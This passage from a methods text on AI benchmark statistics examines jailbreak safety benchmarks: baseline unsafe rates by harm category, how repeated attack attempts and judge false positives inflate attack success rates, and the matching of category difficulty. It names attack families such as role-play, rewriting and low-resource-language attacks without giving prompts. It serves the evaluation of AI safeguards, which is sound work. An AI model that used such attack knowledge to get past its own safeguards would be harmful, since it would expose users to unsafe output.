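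|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
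| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The lowest baselines are uncertain. Even if all 192 responses were independent, a count of 3 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.5%. They aren't independent, because eight responses share each request. A single request that every system answered unsafely would produce a baseline of 4.2%.

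The baselines differ this much even though the same screening rule applied to every harm. One possible reason is that regression to the mean is stronger in categories where systems almost always refuse, because two unsafe verdicts there are more likely to be a fluke. If every request in a category had a 4% chance of an unsafe verdict from each system, about 8% of the requests would get two or more from 12 systems. If the practice prompts were spread evenly over the twelve categories, that would be about 80 of 1,000 candidates, enough to fill the shortlist of 75. On new systems, those requests would again have only a 4% chance of an unsafe verdict.

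The scoring rules may also contribute to the differences in baseline between categories. Judges rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and on whether it gives practical help. In nine categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts. In five categories (hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content), the text itself is the harm, so a complete, usable text can get a 2 for practical help without any instructions. The average baseline in those five categories is 16.3%, compared with 6.8% in the other six. Systems may be less careful about these subjects, but responses may also count as unsafe more easily.

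Unequal baselines make the gaps hard to compare. Across the eleven harms, the correlation between baseline and gap is about −0.91, so the baseline alone predicts most of the differences in Resilience Gap. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because the gap is the unsafe rate under attack minus the baseline. If the 24 violent-crime requests drew too few unsafe responses at baseline by chance, that error also made their gap too large.

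Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more refusal to bypass on the harms that are refused most reliably at baseline. They add that harms with a high baseline have less room to get worse. Both points are true, but the second can't explain much here, because sexual content had almost 80 points of room left and violent crimes had 98, a small difference compared with gaps of −2.64 and 15.11.

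The choice of scale matters here, as it did for models' profiles. The gaps for intellectual property and child sexual exploitation are close in percentage points, but whether the attacks had a similar effect in both domains depends on the measure.

| Measure of the attacks' effect | Intellectual property | Child sexual exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Net share of safe responses lost | 10.0% | 10.1% |
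| Unsafe rate multiplied by | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Gap in logits | 0.58 | 1.15 |

The effects are practically equal by the second measure, but the effect on child sexual exploitation is twice as large by the fourth. None of the four measures is clearly the right one for judging which safeguard is weaker.

Chouldechova and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing harms. Most developers don't try to match the difficulty of requests across categories, so a benchmark may contain the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate test on hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues allow that a comparison makes sense if each category's requests represent what people send to a deployed system. The comparison then measures how often unsafe responses occur in use for each kind of harm, but it doesn't show that a system is inherently more vulnerable to one harm than to another.

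### The number of attempts

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. To specify what a rate estimates, an evaluator must state what counts as success, which distribution of requests the rate is meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, including how many attempts the attacker gets.

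Their main example of the first condition failing is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. With their own method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. With the established method, they generated one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The new method may be better, but we can't tell from these two success rates.

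For a single request with a chance p of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For a category of requests, the result also depends on how p varies from one request to another. The table shows two invented categories with the same success rate on a single try.

| Requests in the category | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
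| One in five always succeeds, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a developer matched the two categories on single-try success rates, the categories would be equally hard at one attempt but very different in difficulty at ten. To match them for a test with many attempts, the developer needs several responses to each request to see how the chance of success varies across requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect with a version of Llama 2, an older open model. They gave it 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries was much higher under settings that made the output more random. Those settings made success less likely for many requests, but they moved a larger number from practically no chance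 to a small one, and a small chance per try becomes a much larger chance over 49 tries.

The baseline therefore needs the same number of attempts as the attacks. In a study by Chu and colleagues, 17 attack methods had about 50 tries per request and the baseline had one. Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack but sampled 50 responses to each of the same requests at a very random setting. They got a success rate of 0.83 against another version of Llama 2. The best attack in the original study had scored 0.88 against that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent strength could have come from repetition.

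Different limits on attempts can also reverse a ranking of attack categories. In the preprint *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on the same 50 requests. Against one model, a rewriting attack that could generate up to 25 responses scored 32 percentage points higher than a fictional-scenario attack that could generate only one. When both could generate at most five, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The researchers note that they also changed how the rewriting attack organized its search, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. They add that equal numbers of responses don't mean equal effort, because some attacks need much more computation to prepare each prompt.

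Adding attacks to a category can raise its score, just as extra attempts can. Suppose a category contains three attacks and each works on a different third of the requests. The average success rate and the best single attack's rate are both 33%. But if a request counts as broken when any of the three succeeds, the category scores 100%. A category with one attack of the same strength would score 33% under every rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used "Top-1" for both the best single attack and success by any attack. A developer whose categories contain different numbers of attacks should average over the attacks, as Maple and colleagues do, or allow the same number from each category.

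### Requests that are not harmful

A category's score is also misleading if a system can comply with some of the requests without doing harm. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. The baseline success rate ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, such as adult content. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't very harmful.

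Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. Many of the requests were questions about whether the model could do something the policy forbids, and didn't include the details it would need to do it. Answering yes to such a question doesn't yet break the policy. Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate above 0.80 in this category as evidence of a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

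The effect on a category is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of requests that are really harmful, α the attack's success rate on those, and c the rate at which the model complies with the others. If the judge counts every case of compliance as a success, the recorded rate is

hα + (1 − h)c

In a category where two of ten requests are harmless, the score is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%, if the model always answers the harmless requests and the attack works on 5% of the rest. At the same attack success rate, a category with ten harmful requests would score 5%. A perfectly safe model would still score 20% in the first category, and could lower that score only by refusing harmless requests.

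Some developers filter out harmless requests automatically. For *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 6,000 candidates and used GPT-4-turbo to remove harmless ones, ending with 25 requests for each of 61 specific harms. Their 12 broader types of harm are not balanced, with between 50 and 325 requests each, because some types contain more specific harms than others. The filter also depends on how one model classifies harm, and it does not make the remaining requests equally hard.

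The MLCommons screening provides a different safeguard, because a request that ten of 12 systems decline to help with is probably one that developers consider harmful. But ranking requests by the number of safe responses excludes those that most systems answer unsafely. Some of these may be harmless, but others may be the requests on which current systems are most dangerous. A human reviewer has to read them to tell which are which, ideally with a written rule for what counts as a violation.

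### Errors by the judge

An automated judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss an unsafe response, and it can flag a safe one. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags (the true positive rate), and f the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). With one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected recorded rate as

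recorded rate = tα + f(1 − α)

They illustrate it with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge assesses 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the recorded rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the implied values of t and f.

| System | True rate | t | f | Judge's accuracy | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

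For example, for system A, 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B looks less safe because the judge flags more of its responses, both rightly and wrongly. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find no difference between the systems.

The same formula applies to categories if t and f can take different values in each. For category c it becomes

recorded rate in c = t_c α_c + f_c(1 − α_c)

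When unsafe responses are rare, safe responses wrongly flagged by the judge can account for most of the recorded rate. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe in each of two categories, and the judge catches 85% of them in both, but it wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in one category and 12% in the other. The recorded rates are then 6.2% and 15.7%. Carefully matching the requests across categories wouldn't remove this difference.

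For the Resilience Gap, both the harm and the presence of an attack matter. If the judge's error rates in a category are the same with and without an attack, false positives partly cancel:

recorded gap in c = (t_c − f_c) × true gap in c

The judge then shrinks the gap without changing its sign, provided it flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones. The shrinkage can differ between categories. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 16 in a category where t − f is 0.8 and as 10 where it is 0.5.

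If an attack changes the judge's error rates, it can create a gap in the recorded rate of unsafe responses even when the system's behavior stays the same. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses 10% of the time with or without an attack, and the judge catches 85% of them in both cases. But the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses to plain requests and 12% of safe responses to transformed ones, perhaps because those responses are more unusual. The recorded rate rises from 11.2% to 19.3%, a gap of 8.1 points, which is slightly more than the overall gap in the MLCommons benchmark. Nothing suggests that all of the MLCommons gap arose this way, and the increases of about 25 points for role-play and 21 points for the smaller systems would require a much larger change in error rates. But judge error could easily produce the small gaps found for several harms and systems.

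Maple and colleagues do report the errors of their judge, which combines several models. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses under attack, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Solving the formula for the true rate with t = 0.836 and f = 0.379 gives −42%, which is impossible.

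The responses used to check the judge must therefore have been unusually difficult, at least on average. At baseline, the judge flagged only 3 of 192 responses about violent crimes. Even if all three flags were wrong, its false positive rate on those responses would be about 1.6%, far below 37.9%. The error rate depends on the kind of response, so a single published figure can't correct the scores for each category.

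The human labels couldn't provide separate figures either. The 859 labeled responses came from only 15 base requests across eleven harms. Most harms can have had only one or two requests, so an error specific to a harm couldn't be told apart from an error specific to a request. The labels also didn't cover two attacks that MLCommons added later. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88), but one person labeled the rest.

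MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system, partly to absorb errors that affect all systems. Division removes only errors that multiply every rate by the same factor, but false positives add to each rate. Suppose that, for every system, the judge flags 85% of unsafe responses (t = 0.85) and 10% of safe ones (f = 0.10), and the true unsafe rates are 5% for the reference system and 20% for another. The recorded rates are 13.8% and 25%. The true ratio is 4, which MLCommons would grade as "poor", but the recorded ratio is 1.8, which it would grade as "fair".

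Real judges can disagree far more than these examples suggest. Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three automated methods. The first counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. The second is a trained classifier, and the third asks a language model whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Across 150 combinations of request and model, attacks in the low-resource-language category succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first method and 2.7% by the third. They ranked first of eight by the first two methods and last by the third.

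Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses to these attacks, which a scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The category scored 83 points above a baseline of 12.7% by the first method, but only 2.7% by the third, which is below a baseline that works out at 8% across the three models.

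No method was consistently the strictest. The classifier found no successes in the fictional-scenario category, while the third method found a success rate of 37.3%. The methods differ partly in how they define success and partly in how often they are wrong. Separating the two requires human labels based on a stated definition, which this study didn't have.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint, provides human labels for responses from four models under five attack conditions, including the plain request. An automated judge had flagged all 6,642 responses as harmful, but human labelers judged only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%, although the preprint attaches its percentages to the wrong groups. The sample isn't representative, because some attacks contributed many more responses than others. The researchers also tested four other judges and found that accuracy varied with the attack,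 the model and the subject of the request, and that attacks which sample many responses benefited most from false positives.

The chance of at least one false success grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of a real one does. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, 100 safe responses to one request have a 63% chance of containing at least one false success. Giving every category the same number of attempts doesn't equalize this effect if the false positive rate differs between categories.

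To correct for false positives, the researchers multiply each recorded success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. For single responses, the result equals tα, where α is the true rate of unsafe responses and t is the share of those that the judge flags. This is lower than the true rate unless t is 1, because it leaves out the unsafe responses that the judge missed. The researchers couldn't estimate t because they had people label only flagged responses, to avoid spending most of their budget on obvious refusals.

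A developer who wants to compare categories needs estimates of both t and f in each one, with and without attacks. People should therefore label random samples of the responses the judge passed and of those it flagged, drawn from many different requests. Covering every combination of harm and attack would be expensive, for the same reasons that small cells are a problem in a blueprint. If the developer has to choose, more of the budget should go to estimating f, the false positive rate, wherever unsafe responses are rare. When 5% of responses are unsafe, an error of 10 points in f changes the recorded rate by 9.5 points, while the same error in t changes it by half a point.

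## Checking whether categories are equally difficult

A developer who plans for equal difficulty may not achieve it. Readers can check a finished benchmark themselves if the developer has published every item's labels and a table of which models answered which items correctly. They count the items in each combination of categories, plot the difficulty of each category, and measure how much difficulty differs between categories. They then look for ranges of difficulty that one category lacks, compare the measured differences with those between random splits of the items, and repeat the analysis with other models.

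Without a table of answers, readers have to rely on predicted difficulty. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), a preprint on programming tasks, proposes using a predicted probability of success as each task's difficulty score. If a benchmark consisted mostly of small fixes in simple repositories, its scores would cluster in a narrow range, which its overall success rate would not show.

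### Counting items and plotting their difficulty

The counting step needs a table for every pair of facets, such as domain against attack type and domain against difficulty band. In a balanced crossed design, the percentages across the columns are the same in every row. Empty cells are a sign of nesting. The split layout in the invented safety benchmark looked balanced when we counted one facet at a time, but half the cells in its table of domain against attack type are empty.

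The tables should also cover properties that the developer didn't treat as facets, such as format, source and scoring rule. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* analyzes a part of Humanity's Last Exam in which questions have between 2 and 21 answer options. A random guess is right half the time with 2 options and about 5% of the time with 21, so a domain with fewer options per question would be easier for that reason alone.

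Results may also depend on how the items are sorted. *GIM* sorts its tasks in two independent ways, by primary category and by free-text label. Reasoning tasks were hard and instruction-following tasks were easy under both, so the difference probably doesn't come from the choice of sorting method.

The next step is to plot a cumulative curve for each category, showing the share of its items at or below each level of difficulty. If two categories have the same distribution of difficulty, their curves coincide. If one curve lies entirely to the right of the other, its category is harder throughout. Here are two invented categories of five items each, with difficulties in logits.

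| | Easiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Physics | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At a difficulty of 0, the law curve has reached 60% and the physics curve 40%. The differences in the last row average 0.6 logits. Statisticians call this average the 1-Wasserstein distance, and it equals the area between the two curves. If the categories have different numbers of items, the reader compares percentiles instead of ranks.

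This distance captures differences that comparing averages would miss. If every item in one category has a difficulty of 0.5 and the items in another are split evenly between −2 and 3, both categories average 0.5, but the distance between them is 2.5 logits.

A few badly estimated items can distort both the averages and the distance. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that fits IRT models to MMLU, calculates difficulty as a ratio with discrimination in the denominator. If an item barely separates strong models from weak ones, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is unstable. With a numerator of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.01, the difficulty is 50 logits, and that one item raises the average of a 100-item category by half a logit. It helps to list such items separately and compare medians as well as averages.

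Items that no model solved can also disappear from the curves. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, all 29 models failed 85 of the 513 questions, and the researchers removed these questions before estimating difficulty. The reported median difficulty for each subject therefore leaves out the hardest sixth of the questions. If most of those questions came from one subject, that subject would look easier than it is. It helps to print next to each curve the number of items that every model failed and the number that every model passed.

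### How far a mismatch can move a score

Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to compare a whole benchmark with a target distribution of difficulty. Each of the benchmark's n items has a weight of 1/n, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance this weight must move along the difficulty scale to match the target. They rescale difficulty so that a benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. A distance of 0.10 then means an average move of a tenth of the range.

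Their first theorem limits how much a mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. Let W be the distance between the benchmark and the target, and let L be the steepest slope of the gap between the models, which is the most that the gap changes per unit of difficulty. Then

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × W

To see why, we can turn the benchmark into the target by moving its items one at a time. Moving one item by a distance d changes the gap on that item by at most L × d, and the average gap by at most L × d / n. Together, the moves change the average gap by at most L times the average distance moved, which is L × W. If the gap under the target is larger than this, the benchmark must rank the two models in the right order.

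In the law and physics example, model A led by 10 points on easy items and model B by 15 on hard ones, with easy items making up 80% of law and 20% of physics. If the easy items are at 0.25 and the hard ones at 0.75, turning the law mix into the physics mix means moving 60% of the weight by 0.5, so the distance is 0.30. The gap between the models changes by 25 points over a distance of 0.5, so the slope is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, or 15 points. A's lead went from 5 points in law to −10 in physics, a shift equal to the bound.

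The shift reaches the bound because all the weight moves in the same direction and the gap changes at the same rate throughout. Using 0.25 and 0.75 doesn't affect the result, because putting the easy items at 0 and the hard ones at 1 would double the distance and halve the slope.

Comparing two categories this way extends the method, because Sun and colleagues test only whole benchmarks against a target. The inequality holds for any two distributions, but it assumes that a model's success depends on difficulty alone. A model must therefore do equally well on law and physics items of the same difficulty, which was true in the example by construction. In a real benchmark, once the reader has ruled out chance and errors in the difficulty estimates, a shift larger than L × W would suggest that something other than difficulty affects how the models perform in the two domains.

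Readers rarely know L, but the one-parameter IRT formula limits it. Under that formula, a model's chance of success changes by at most 25 points per logit of difficulty, so if two categories are 0.3 logits apart, the mismatch can change one model's score by at most 7.5 points from one category to the other. The gap between two models whose abilities are 1 logit apart changes by at most about 9 points per logit, so the same mismatch can change the gap by at most 2.8 points. A mismatch can therefore be tolerable for comparing two models' profiles but too large for comparing one model's scores in two domains.

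These bounds apply to expected scores, but real scores also vary by chance. For n items that each model answers k times, Sun and colleagues add √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)) to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 items, 8 answers each and δ = 0.05, this adds 4.3 points.

### The case for a uniform target

Measuring a benchmark's distance from a target distribution requires a target, and most developers don't state one. Sun and colleagues propose the uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale. Their argument is about the worst case. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points on half of the scale and the two are level on the other half, but we don't know which half has the lead. With equal weight on both halves, the benchmark shows a lead of 10 points either way. With 80% of the weight on the easy half, it shows 16 points if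 the lead is on that half and 4 if it is on the hard half. Sun and colleagues prove that only the uniform distribution preserves the average lead wherever on the scale the lead occurs.

They present this as a default for when the intended use is unknown, and say it is not the best choice in general. A bank that knows what mix of questions its customers ask should use that mix instead.

We also can't use the theorem to choose the scale on which items should be spread uniformly. It holds fixed the average lead over the rescaled difficulty range, which already gives equal weight to equal stretches of that range. If we fixed the average over another scale, such as the logarithm of human solving time, the same proof would lead to a uniform spread on that scale instead. The two targets can require quite different sets of items.

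Rescaling adds another problem, because the easiest and hardest items set the ends of the scale. If a large benchmark has items spread evenly from −2 to 2 logits, its distance from uniform is almost zero. Adding one item at 6 logits moves all the others into the lower half of the scale and raises the distance to about 0.25. The estimated difficulty of items that no model solves depends heavily on the prior, so the choice of prior may determine the top of the scale.

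When comparing categories, it's safer to keep the distances in logits. Any rescaling needs to use the same two endpoints for every category. If law items are spread evenly from −2 to 0 logits and physics items from 0 to 2, rescaling each category separately makes the two look identical.

Sun and colleagues calculated the distance from uniform for 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including math, coding and medicine. Ten had a distance of 0.10 or more. The largest was 0.178, for the science test ScienceQA, and the smallest was 0.036, for CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark. Errors in the difficulty estimates typically change a distance by about 0.01, which could move one or two benchmarks across 0.10 but does not change the overall pattern.

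But a distance of 0.10 is not unusual for a large benchmark. If 500 difficulties follow a bell curve, as they often do on human tests, their distance from uniform is about 0.12 after rescaling. The distance also tends to grow with the number of items, because a larger benchmark has more extreme items at both ends. All ten benchmarks above the line have at least 164 items. The practical effect may also be small. If the gap between two models changed steadily by 20 points from the easiest item to the hardest, a distance of 0.10 could distort their comparison by at most 2 points.

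Sun and colleagues also tested whether a more uniform mix gives better rankings. They removed items from each of eight math benchmarks to bring it closer to uniform, then compared its ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random raised it only to 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three of the eight did not change.

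### Ranges of difficulty with no items

Two categories may be close in average difficulty even though one has no items in some part of the range. MMLU has extreme examples of such gaps. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* shows that for each marketing item, more than half of the 4,272 models answered correctly, while for most abstract algebra items, fewer than half did. Comparing models' strengths in the two subjects at equal difficulty would require discarding most of the algebra items, because MMLU has no hard marketing items to match them.

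For a whole benchmark, Sun and colleagues measure missing ranges by the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the rescaled difficulty range that contains no items. A large gap matters most to developers who use a benchmark to monitor training. Suppose training improves a model only on items of difficulty 0.40 to 0.55, and the benchmark has no items between 0.38 and 0.56. The model's chance of success then stays the same on every item, so repeating the benchmark cannot reveal the improvement.

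By their theorem, if an improvement could be confined to a range no wider than the maximum gap, then in the worst case no statistical test detects it more often than it raises a false alarm. If the improvement covers a wider range, at least one item must fall inside it, and enough repeated answers to that item will eventually reveal the change. This second result applies to a test that examines items individually. The overall score may hardly change, since a 50-point improvement on one of 500 items adds only 0.1 points.

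Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a maximum gap of 0.10 or more. The two largest gaps were 0.217 for AMC23 and 0.179 for AIME24, both math competitions. Only the coding benchmark HumanEval was above 0.10 on both the maximum gap and the distance from uniform.

Six of the eight benchmarks have 50 items or fewer, and small benchmarks have wide gaps even when their items are well chosen. If 30 difficulties were scattered at random and then rescaled, the largest gap would average about 0.14, so the gap of 0.119 in AIME26, which has 30 items, is unremarkable. Sun and colleagues reply, correctly, that a gap limits what a small benchmark can detect whatever its cause. The gaps in the two larger benchmarks are harder to explain by size. HumanEval has 164 items, for which a random scatter would leave a largest gap of about 0.035, but its gap is 0.165. Within a benchmark, too, a category with 30 items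 will have wider gaps than one with 300.

BenchFill fills gaps in difficulty by rewriting existing items to a target difficulty. In eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%.

They also trained three models to improve near a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26. None of the three improvements was statistically significant on the original 30 items, but all three were after they added one BenchFill item to each benchmark. The published averages imply that success on the added item rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. Such large jumps suggest that the training targeted items very similar to the added one. The experiment shows that an item placed in a gap can detect a change there, but not how often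 ordinary training produces improvements that existing benchmarks miss.

### Comparing with random splits

Two categories will differ somewhat in difficulty even if a developer assigns items to them at random. The five law items and five physics items are 0.6 logits apart, but no other way of dividing those ten items into two groups of five gives a smaller distance. The distance alone is therefore no evidence of a real difference between the categories, although the physics items are harder at every rank, which may indicate one.

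To find out what chance would produce, a reader shuffles the category labels among the items, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If N shuffles produce c distances at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

*UtilityBench* (2026), a preprint, uses this formula to test whether people and language models agree on which errors matter most. None of its 9,999 shuffles matched the observed agreement, so the p-value is 1/10,000.

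The table shows what to expect from chance alone if difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The last column uses the limit of 25 points per logit.

| Items in each category | Average distance by chance | Most it could move one model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 logits | 9 points |
| 100 | 0.18 logits | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06 logits | 1.4 points |

A distance that is typical of random splits can still distort scores. With 25 items per category, an unlucky draw may make one category noticeably harder, and readers who compare those scores will be misled whether the cause was chance or design. The shuffles show whether the developer's selection method probably made one category harder, and the distance shows how much the difference could matter. In very large categories, a distance too small to affect any conclusion can have a tiny p-value.

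Shuffling individual items gives the wrong answer if the items come in groups. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* points out that items within an MMLU subject share a topic, source, authorship and format, so the effective number of independent observations is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 items. It finds that features of the text explain about twice as much of the variation in difficulty in the 19 science and math subjects as in the others. But about 8% of arbitrary groups of 19 subjects produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.08). The units to shuffle are therefore whole subjects in a benchmark like MMLU, and whole base requests in a jailbreak benchmark where several attacks share each request.

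This can leave very few possible shuffles. With three subjects in each of two categories, there are only ten ways to divide the six subjects into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however different the categories are.

### Repeating the check with other models

All of these steps use difficulties estimated from one panel of models. Repeating them with a second panel shows whether the result depends on the choice of models. The second panel should share no model families with the first and include models at least as strong as the ones readers want to compare. The two panels' difficulty scales don't need a common zero point, because adding a constant to every difficulty doesn't change the differences between categories.

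Comparing random halves of the same panel is not a substitute for comparing early models with recent ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports that item difficulties correlated at 0.992 between random halves, but at 0.832 between early and recent models. If each set of estimates has the same standard deviation as the full set, 2.24 logits, an item's difficulty typically changes by about 1.3 logits between early and recent models, compared with about 0.3 logits between random halves.

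Changes of that size in single items could still average out within a category, so the reader needs to recalculate the difference in difficulty between categories for each panel rather than rely on the correlation. If physics items are 0.8 logits harder than law items for one panel and 0.1 logits harder for another, the first panel was probably weak in physics, and using its answers to match the categories would be a mistake.

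With a small panel, it's also worth rerunning the same estimate from different random starting points. In a study of Humanity's Last Exam, doing this changed the difficulty values but not which subjects were hardest and easiest, so the study's ranking of subjects is more reliable than the exact differences in difficulty between them.

### Why balance expires

A benchmark that is balanced when published can be unbalanced two years later, even if its items haven't changed. This happens most easily when the developer has matched only the categories' average scores. The table shows scores under the one-parameter formula for the category where every item has a difficulty of 0.5 and the category whose items are split between −2 and 3.

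| Model's ability | All items at 0.5 | Half at −2, half at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% |

A developer whose models all had an ability of about 0.5 would consider the categories perfectly matched. The stronger model, however, solves nearly all the items at −2 and 0.5 but fails half of those at 3, so it appears 17 points weaker in the second category, although nothing about that domain is special. The developer could have seen the problem from the start by comparing cumulative curves. If the whole curves match, and not just the averages, the formula predicts equal scores for models of any ability.

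Curves that match now can diverge later, because new models don't improve equally on everything. In the preprint *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether recent progress has been greater on hard tasks. In METR's data, recent gains seem to have shifted toward longer tasks, but most of this shift also appears in a one-parameter model where a single ability rises over time. Models already scored near the maximum on short tasks, so only the longer ones had room for visible gains.

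Meng and colleagues then looked for an effect beyond the ceiling in LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with difficulty labels (easy, medium or hard) from human contests. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then used those estimates to predict the models' results on hard problems. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise success on hard problems from 18% to 25%. The size of the effect depends on an assumption about how sharply hard problems separate models, and 0.40 is their most conservative estimate. They limit the claim to competitive programming.

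If recent training has made hard coding problems easier for models but not hard law questions, coding and law categories that were once equally difficult will no longer be. If half the items in each category are hard, a 7-point gain on the hard coding items would put the two categories' average scores 3.5 points apart.

Items that every strong model solves also stop contributing to comparisons, and categories may reach that stage at different times. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest level observed and can't be told apart statistically. Their index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when the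 gap is small compared with that error.

Readers could calculate this index for each category, but its value depends heavily on how the formula uses the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. With 1,000 items and top scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.89, which they would classify as high saturation. Using 1,000 instead of its square root gives 0.03, or low saturation. When they made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but 82% of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation bands. The index is therefore better for ranking categories by saturation than for deciding whether a particular category is saturated.

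An alternative is to count saturated items directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a preprint, counts an item as saturated when the strongest reference models all solve it. As the researchers required more models to solve each item, the number of saturated items fell faster in some domains than in others. Anyone using this method should therefore vary the number of models required before concluding that one domain has saturated faster than another.

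Developers can slow the loss of balance by recording the panel and date for each difficulty estimate and repeating the audit when a clearly stronger generation of models appears. Restoring balance usually means adding hard items, which cost the most. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a preprint on the economics of evaluation, notes that many people can write and check easy and medium items, but far fewer can write and check items at the frontier of a specialized field. The categories that most need new hard items may therefore be the last to get them.

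## Checking whether categories and items measure the same thing for every model

Categories that are equally difficult may still be redundant. If every model's law score almost perfectly predicts its physics score, a leaderboard that shows both adds little information over one that shows either. A single item can also be easier for one developer's models than for another's, even when the models are equally able overall. Benchmark developers can check for both problems using the table of answers they used to estimate difficulty.

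### Correlations between categories

The simplest check is to calculate the correlation between models' scores in each pair of categories. A correlation near 1 means a model's standing in one category almost determines its standing in the other.

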